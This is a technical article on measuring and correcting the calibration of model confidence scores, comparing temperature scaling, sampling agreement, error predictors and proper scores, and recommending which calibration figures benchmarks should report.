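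SimpleQA is a case where a single temperature is not enough. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90%, and 10% of the time when it states 30%. It is overconfident in both cases, but correcting the first takes a T of about 5.4 and correcting the second takes a T of about 0.39. Platt scaling corrects both with a slope of 0.85 and an offset of −1.47. Something similar may explain why temperature scaling barely helped the two smaller models, since SimpleQA is hard and they probably got most of it wrong.

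The experiment used older models, including GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason before answering. It therefore doesn't test whether GPT-6 Astra's stated confidences are as easy to correct.

### Asking the same question again

A customer can send the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, instead of asking for a percentage. The last section described how to group answers by meaning. This method works without probabilities from the company, but the answers must vary from one attempt to the next.

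Mbacke and colleagues generated 21 answers to each question. They generated the first at the most predictable setting and scored it. They sampled the other 20 at a temperature of 1 to see how much the model's answers varied. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so a customer would have to generate all 21 answers at its default temperature.

They compared three ways of turning this variation into a score, including semantic entropy. None gives a probability that an answer is right, so they used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

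On SimpleQA, agreement gave GPT-4.1 an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.632 for stated confidence. On SciQ, stated confidence was much better, at 0.895 against 0.653, possibly because a model choosing among four options often repeats the same wrong choice. The better method therefore depends on the task, and a customer needs labelled examples to identify it.

Temperature scaling can't close these gaps, because it doesn't change the order of the stated confidences.

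Repeated answers are also expensive. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, cost $10 per million output tokens at its release in September 2026, according to OpenAI. At 500 output tokens per answer, a million questions cost $5,000 to answer once and $105,000 to answer 21 times each. Collecting a thousand calibration examples this way to fit the correction would cost only about $105, so most of the expense comes from using the score afterward.

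### Training a separate model to predict errors

A third approach is to train another model to predict whether an answer is right. Mbacke and colleagues argue that companies rarely deploy a language model without first testing it on labelled examples, so they might as well train a predictor on the results.

The method splits the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set, which records how well the language model has done before. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar reference questions by comparing numerical representations of the text. The predictor receives each reference question's similarity to the new one and whether the model answered it correctly, along with the scores from the 21 sampled answers.

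Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for an answer about a medieval treaty but got only 6 of the 20 most similar questions right. The predictor can use those results to lower the confidence for that answer, whereas a single temperature applies the same rescaling to every question.

The predictor is simple. Mbacke and colleagues tried logistic regression, which gives a weight to each input, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They also applied temperature scaling to the predictor's output. The predictor needs negligible computation compared with generating the answers.

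| Questions (GPT-4.1) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, predictor | ECE, stated confidence after scaling | ECE, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

Across all three model sizes, the predictor had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, and its ECE never exceeded 0.04. It didn't always beat scaled stated confidence on ECE, but it avoided the large errors that sometimes remained after scaling. These results may slightly overstate the predictor's performance, because the researchers report the better of the two kinds of predictor for each measure.

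Much of the improvement in ranking depends on the 20 extra answers. When the predictor used only the stated confidence and the record of similar questions, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA was 0.667, not much better than the 0.632 for stated confidence alone. Its ECE was 0.088, still about half the ECE after temperature scaling.

This approach can also go badly wrong. With its default settings, an earlier predictor called APRICOT had an ECE of 0.966 for GPT-4.1 on SciQ because it gave almost no confidence to answers that were nearly all correct. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that tuning APRICOT for each task would probably have helped. Their own method needs a separate predictor for each dataset and enough labelled questions to find close matches. The datasets they used had 4,326 to 10,000 questions.

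### Why a closed model is not beyond correction

In principle, a customer with enough labelled examples can recalibrate any numerical score, for instance by histogram binning. If answers with a score of 7 are right 62% of the time, binning replaces the 7 with 62%. The new scores are calibrated on data like those examples, whether the original scores came from logits, a stated percentage or the length of the answer.

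But calibrating a poor confidence score doesn't make it useful. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, calibration won't help the customer tell which answers to check.

Models that use only a few round numbers have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 800 of 1,000 answers and 90% for the other 200, and is right on 72% of the first group and 62% of the second. After correction, it still has only two levels of confidence, so a company with enough staff to check 100 answers knows to take them from the 200 but has to pick which ones at random. Temperature scaling also can't change a stated confidence of 100%, just as with unanimous samples. The customer has to replace it with something like 99% first, and the choice of number affects the result.

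Labelling the answers often takes the most work. With 400 labelled answers and an accuracy of 70%, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is good enough for many uses. An expert who takes two minutes per answer would need about 13 hours to mark all 400. Comparing six models after correction would take about 80 hours, because the expert has to mark each model's answers separately. Questions with a single short answer take much less time, since software can do most of the marking.

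People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form don't have these labels, though Mbacke and colleagues point out that a company may already have them if it was going to test the model anyway.

### When the company changes the model

A correction fitted to one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Suppose a customer has fitted T = 3.5, which lowers a stated 95% to 70%. The company then improves the model, which still states 95% but is now right 85% of the time. The old correction makes its confidence 15 points too low, while the uncorrected confidence would be 10 points too high, so the customer would do better to remove the correction.

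Some names offered to customers don't refer to a fixed model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products. It also announces these updates, so customers can refit the temperature after each one.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had fitted a correction on image questions before the fix would have had to collect new answers and refit it.

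Customers can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. But as of October 2026, OpenAI's reference lists the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models only under undated names. The reference also describes a fingerprint that customers can use to detect changes in OpenAI's systems, though the description appears under a setting that the company is phasing out.

Providers eventually retire even dated versions of a model. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano, one of the models in the August 2026 experiment, to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were due to follow on December 11, about 16 months after GPT-5's release. A customer who switches to a replacement must collect new answers from it and fit a new correction, though the old questions may still be usable.

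These dates show how often a customer might need to refit, but some updates may barely affect calibration. A customer can only find out by keeping a set of labelled questions and rerunning them after each update.

### Who should do the work

The developer is better placed to correct errors that most customers share. It has access to the logits and internal layers, and it knows when the model is about to change. If a thousand customers each mark 400 answers, many will find roughly the same overconfidence. The developer could measure it once, then either train the model to state better percentages or return a corrected confidence with each answer.

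But the developer can't fit a correction for every use. Suppose the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time for a law firm and 65% of the time for a clinic. A shared correction to 70% reduces their errors from 20 and 30 points to 5 points each. If the answers are right 90% of the time for the law firm and 50% for the clinic, the same correction lowers the clinic's error from 45 points to 20 but raises the law firm's from 5 to 20. How well a shared correction works depends on how much customers' questions differ, and the experiments on changed data suggest the differences can be large.

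The most sensible division of work is for the developer to correct the general calibration error before release, and for customers with serious uses to check the result on their own questions. Those customers would need fewer labeled examples to confirm that the correction works than the thousands needed to build a predictor themselves. They would still depend on the developer to tell them when the model changes.

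The argument for omitting calibration from benchmarks depends on deployers being able to fix it easily. Some customers of closed models can. A company can fit a temperature in under a second if it has a few hundred labelled questions and its model version is stable and gives informative percentages. The result may be as good as GPT-4.1's on Natural Questions. Without labels, a customer cannot fit the correction or find out that the model needs one.

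## Which calibration figure a benchmark should report

Users who can correct a model's confidence and users who can't consult the same benchmarks, but they need different figures. Organizers have five main options:

| Figure | What a user learns from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ECE as released | How far off the confidence is without a correction | Ranks models by an error that some users can remove |
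| ECE after scaling on matched data | How much error remains once a user fits T | Assumes labels from the same kind of data |
| ECE on changed data, with T fitted on the original data | How well an old correction holds up | Depends on which changes the organizers chose |
| Brier score or log loss, before and after scaling | How good the probabilities are overall, and how much a temperature improves them | Mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart |
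| Accuracy after declining a fixed share of cases | How many mistakes remain if a person takes the doubtful cases | Ignores whether the confidence numbers are right |

### How the choice changes the ranking

In the ImageNet results, ViT has a lower ECE than ConvNeXt before scaling but a higher one afterwards. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, looked for such reversals among 117,702 networks, which they produced by training 39,234 designs for small image networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the networks' ranking by ECE before scaling had almost no correlation with their ranking afterwards, and the other two datasets gave similar results. ECE before scaling would therefore be almost useless for choosing among these networks to someone who planned to fit a temperature.

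The calibration ranking also changed between datasets. ECE on CIFAR-10 did not correlate with ECE on ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the correlation was negative. These networks are closely related, so small differences may determine their ranking, as probably happened with the satellite image models. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a calibration ranking from one task to choose a model for another.

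### Why ECE is a weak basis for a leaderboard

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 62% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 68% confidence and gets 60% right. If one bin runs from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, and ECE is zero. If the analyst splits that bin at 65%, confidence and accuracy differ by 8 points in each half, and ECE is 0.08.

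ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is about 80% confident in every answer, and an analyst sorts 1,500 of its answers into 15 narrow bins of 100. By chance alone, the share correct in each bin will differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average. ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps don't cancel, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.03 instead of zero. With 15,000 answers in the same 15 bins, its ECE would be about 0.01.

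This noise matters most after scaling, when little real error remains. That probably explains another result from Tao and colleagues, who calculated ECE with between 5 and 500 bins. After scaling, typical ECE doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500, and the rankings with 100 and 500 bins were barely correlated. The number of bins mattered much less before scaling. Tao and colleagues recommend trying several numbers of bins when comparing models after a correction.

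The third weakness is that a model can get an excellent ECE by ignoring the question. Suppose the answer to 70% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions is "yes". A model that answers "yes, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. A useful model that is right 90% of the time and always 93% confident has an ECE of 0.03, so it ranks lower. The Brier score ranks the useful model first, with a score of 0.18 compared with 0.42 for the constant guess.

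*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on yes-or-no tasks with tabular data, including a baseline that always predicts how common each class is. The baseline had the best average rank on a measure based on ECE, but only three of the other 20 classifiers tended to do worse on log loss.

The best defence of ECE is that it usually agrees with other measures. Tao and colleagues found that it ranked their networks in much the same order as most alternatives, including log loss and the Brier score. The main exceptions were measures that score each class separately. One of these, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, ranked the networks on ImageNet in roughly the opposite order to widely used measures. But nobody had designed the networks in this study to get a good ECE. Leaderboard entrants can adjust their outputs to improve their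 ECE, so organizers can't count on the same agreement there.

### Measuring calibration by fitting a curve to the test data

In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) propose estimating calibration error by fitting a correction curve to the test data itself and measuring how far it moves the model's confidences on average. If the curve turns every 90% into 80%, the estimated error at that confidence is 10 points. Any existing correction method can supply the curve. In their experiments, curves from Platt scaling and isotonic regression were typically closer to the true relationship between confidence and accuracy than ordinary reliability diagrams were.

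Kängsepp and colleagues discuss two risks of fitting a curve to test data. A flexible curve will follow random noise in the sample, which distorts the estimated error. A rigid curve may be unable to take the right shape, which would also make the estimate inaccurate.

They reply that ordinary ECE already runs both risks, because it is also a fit to the test data. If an evaluator shifts all the confidences in a bin by the same amount, the shift that gives the lowest Brier score is the bin's accuracy minus its average confidence. In the toy example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the bin with an average confidence of 0.56 and 30% correct would get a shift of −0.26. Averaging the sizes of these shifts over all the predictions gives exactly the ECE. The number of bins therefore sets how flexible the fit is. An evaluator can choose that number by cross-validation, fitting the shifts on part of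 the test data with various numbers of bins and keeping the number that works best on the rest.

The risk is greater if an evaluator fits the correction to a model's probabilities on the same test data used to score them. By a standard approximation, fitting k parameters to n examples makes the average log loss on those examples look too low by about k/n. For one temperature and 1,000 questions, that is 0.001, too little to matter in most comparisons. Vector scaling with 100 classes fits 200 parameters if each class also gets an offset, so log loss on 1,000 questions would look about 0.2 too low, although the approximation is rough at that size. Fitting on one half of the test set and scoring on the other, as is done for the calibrated log-likelihood, avoids the problem.

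### Using a proper score before and after correction

Berta and colleagues built CalArena to compare correction methods fairly. It contains the saved predictions of many models on tables of data and on images, in seven collections with nearly 2,000 experiments in total. Each experiment pairs one trained model with one dataset. They fit every correction on held-out predictions and score it on test predictions by its post-hoc improvement:

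$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(g(f(x_i)), y_i)$$

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for input x, g is the correction, y is the true answer and ℓ is a proper score. The measure is the average loss before correction minus the average loss after it, so a positive value means the correction lowered the average loss.

A correction uses only the model's outputs, so it can't improve refinement, and any fall in the loss must come from lower calibration error. The correction can worsen refinement by giving the same probability to two groups the model had separated. That raises the loss after correction, so the method is credited with a smaller improvement.

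ECE doesn't penalize a correction for reducing accuracy. On ImageNet, one form of histogram binning lowered ECE by 2.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 3.2 points from temperature scaling, but it also reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points. The method sorts the probabilities for each class into about ten bins with equal numbers of images, so the top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of all images, even though only one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish. Every image in that bin then gets a probability of about 1% for goldfish, however sure the model was. An average image falls into the top bin of about 100 classes, which is probably why the corrected model could no longer pick the right class. Its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so its ECE was still low.

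Temperature scaling did reasonably well in CalArena but was rarely among the best methods. The ranks below are based on average improvement in the Brier score and include the uncorrected model as one entry. The improvements are multiplied by 100.

| Collection | Experiments | Rank of temperature scaling | Its improvement | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | 11th of 20 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
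| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | 11th of 20 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 12th of 20 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Older tabular models, more classes | 520 | 9th of 18 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Newer tabular models, more classes | 84 | 9th of 18 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 7th of 18 | 4.09 | 5.17 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 3rd of 9 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

In six of the seven collections, temperature scaling achieved between 56% and 81% of the best method's improvement. In the seventh, the models had almost no error that any method could correct. The differences on tabular data are small compared with the variation between datasets, so the exact ranks there mean little. On image classification with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling, which penalizes large parameters to prevent overfitting, performed best. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which temperature scaling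 cannot do. The comparison includes no language models.

A benchmark that ranks models should headline the losses before and after temperature scaling rather than the improvement, because the worst-calibrated models have the most room to improve. In the earlier example, a user without labels would choose B based on the losses before scaling (0.93 for A, 0.56 for B), while a user who can fit a temperature would choose A based on the losses after scaling (0.50 for A, 0.56 for B). If the user without labels chose A, their loss would be 0.43 higher than if they could scale it.

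Organizers still have to choose a proper score. On the older tabular models with two classes, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.002 but worsened log loss by 0.16. Isotonic regression can give the true answer a probability of zero, which makes log loss infinite (software usually substitutes a very large number). Berta and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score. The same problem would arise with chatbots that state 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

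When a model gives a single written answer and a confidence, the Brier score measures only how well the model predicted whether it was right. A model that gets 3% of questions right and always states 3% confidence scores 0.06, while one that gets half right and always states 50% scores 0.50 (lower is better). The first looks far better because its failures are easy to predict. On a hard test such as Humanity's Last Exam, this Brier score would be misleading without accuracy next to it. Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, because the score uses the probability the model gave to the true option.

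### A working case with language models

In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) recalibrate every model they benchmark. They study decision models, which read a situation and a question and return a probability for each listed option without writing any text. The best known is Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe. They compare Jev with open language models, whose probabilities they read from the logits of the answer letters.

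Their test set, OpenDecisions, has 2,352 questions. Its Capability score is the average of an accuracy score, adjusted for guessing, and a calibration score based mainly on ECE. For each system, they fitted three temperatures, one each for questions that involve choosing an option, answering yes or no, and giving a rating. They used the same 3,884 questions outside the test set to fit every system. They allowed no temperature below one, so the correction could lower a system's confidence but never raise it.

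| System | Capability as released | Capability with temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| deck31b | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.0 | 63.6 |

Jev ranks first of the six systems without temperature scaling and fourth with it. Geuter and colleagues reported the higher of the two scores for each outside system, including Jev, which puts Jev second, behind deck31b. Many of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is about two points for several of the comparisons they report. Gemma 4 31B's 5.3-point deficit to Qwen3.6-27B is larger than that, and it disappeared after scaling. A benchmark that published only raw scores would have made Gemma look much worse than Qwen, even though its calibration was easy to correct.

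Geuter and colleagues banned temperatures below one because the sharper probabilities they produce did not carry over to the test questions. For a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained further, the fitted temperatures were below one and lowered its score from 66.6 to 64.6. But the ban can favour overconfident systems, because it allows them to be corrected and leaves underconfident ones as they are. Applied to the image models, it would leave ConvNeXt with its uncorrected ECE of 0.094 and keep it behind ViT.

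Some scores also fell despite the overall gains. Gemma 4 31B needed temperatures of about 6 to 7, which flattened its probabilities so much that its accuracy figure for rating questions fell from 64.5 to 54.1. The scorer uses the average of the predicted ratings, and flattening pulls that average towards the middle of the scale. Gemma's Capability also fell from 76.3 to 52.5 on the 35 questions whose correct probabilities are known exactly, which test calibration most directly. The size of that drop is uncertain with so few questions, but it suggests that a temperature that helps on average can do harm on a particular kind of question.

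Averaging accuracy with calibration doesn't solve the constant-guess problem either. A model that gave every option the same probability would score about zero on accuracy and nearly 100 on calibration, so its Capability would be a little under 50. The version of Gemma 4 31B without instruction training scored only 37.2 when the researchers used a prompt format it had never seen.

### Abstaining at a fixed rate or a fixed cutoff

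Accuracy at a fixed rate of abstention can favour a model that makes more mistakes overall. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 questions right, with its mistakes spread evenly over its confidence levels. Model B gets 88 right, but 10 of its 12 mistakes are among its 20 least confident answers. If each model abstains on the 20 questions where it is least confident, A is still right on 90% of the rest, while B is right on 78 of 80, or 97.5%. A benchmark should report accuracy at several abstention rates, since A is better for a user who needs every question answered. It also needs a rule for ties in confidence, because many language models give the same few percentages repeatedly.

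A fixed cutoff is riskier, because developers can adjust their probabilities to clear it. JevBench, a public leaderboard for decision models, counts a yes-or-no answer as wrong if the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. The software that Geuter and colleagues released with their trained models moves any probability in that range to 19.9% or 80.1%, whichever is nearer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns no accuracy credit, while reporting 80.1% earns it 60% of the time.

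Their best model, Jeff-1.1-Large, scores 88.7 on OpenDecisions with or without the JevBench rule. StartLux-27B Instant scores 88.5 without the rule and 83.1 with it. The rule turns a near tie into a lead of more than five points, mostly because one team adapted its outputs to the scoring. A proper score removes the incentive to do that. Under the Brier score, reporting 80.1% instead of the true 60% raises the expected loss from 0.48 to 0.56.

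### What each option costs

By a rough estimate from Geuter and colleagues' figures, Jeff-1.1-Large takes an average of 0.058 seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor, or about two seconds if it writes out reasoning for half of the questions. These estimates assume a test of 2,352 questions that already have answer keys, run one at a time.

| Figure | Extra labelled questions | Time per model, no reasoning | Time per model, some reasoning |
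|---|---|---|---|
| ECE as released | None | 2 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Accuracy at fixed abstention | None | 2 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| ECE or proper score after scaling, T fitted on halves of the test set | None | 2 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| The same, T fitted on a separate set | 3,884 | 6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| ECE on 80 altered versions of the test | None, if the answers stay the same | 3 hours | 4.4 days |

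Fitting T adds almost nothing to these times. Writing answer keys for a separate calibration set could take far longer than running the models. At two minutes per question, 3,884 questions would take about 130 hours, though organizers would do this only once for all models. Splitting the test set avoids that work, but it fits each model's temperature on data exactly like the test data, and many users won't have calibration data that matches their own questions so closely.

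Tests on changed data take the most work. The table's 80 versions match the number of altered copies of each image dataset that Ovadia and colleagues used, but five could be enough for a benchmark. Blurring a photograph rarely changes the right label, but rewording a question can change its answer, so someone would have to check the altered questions. Data from a new hospital or country need entirely new labels, which would take about 33 hours per 1,000 cases on the same assumption.

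A benchmark that already collects probabilities can report a proper score before and after temperature scaling, along with accuracy at a few abstention rates, using no more labels or model runs than raw ECE requires. Organizers who can run only one extra experiment would learn more from a small labelled set of data from a shifted distribution than from a larger calibration set for fitting T.
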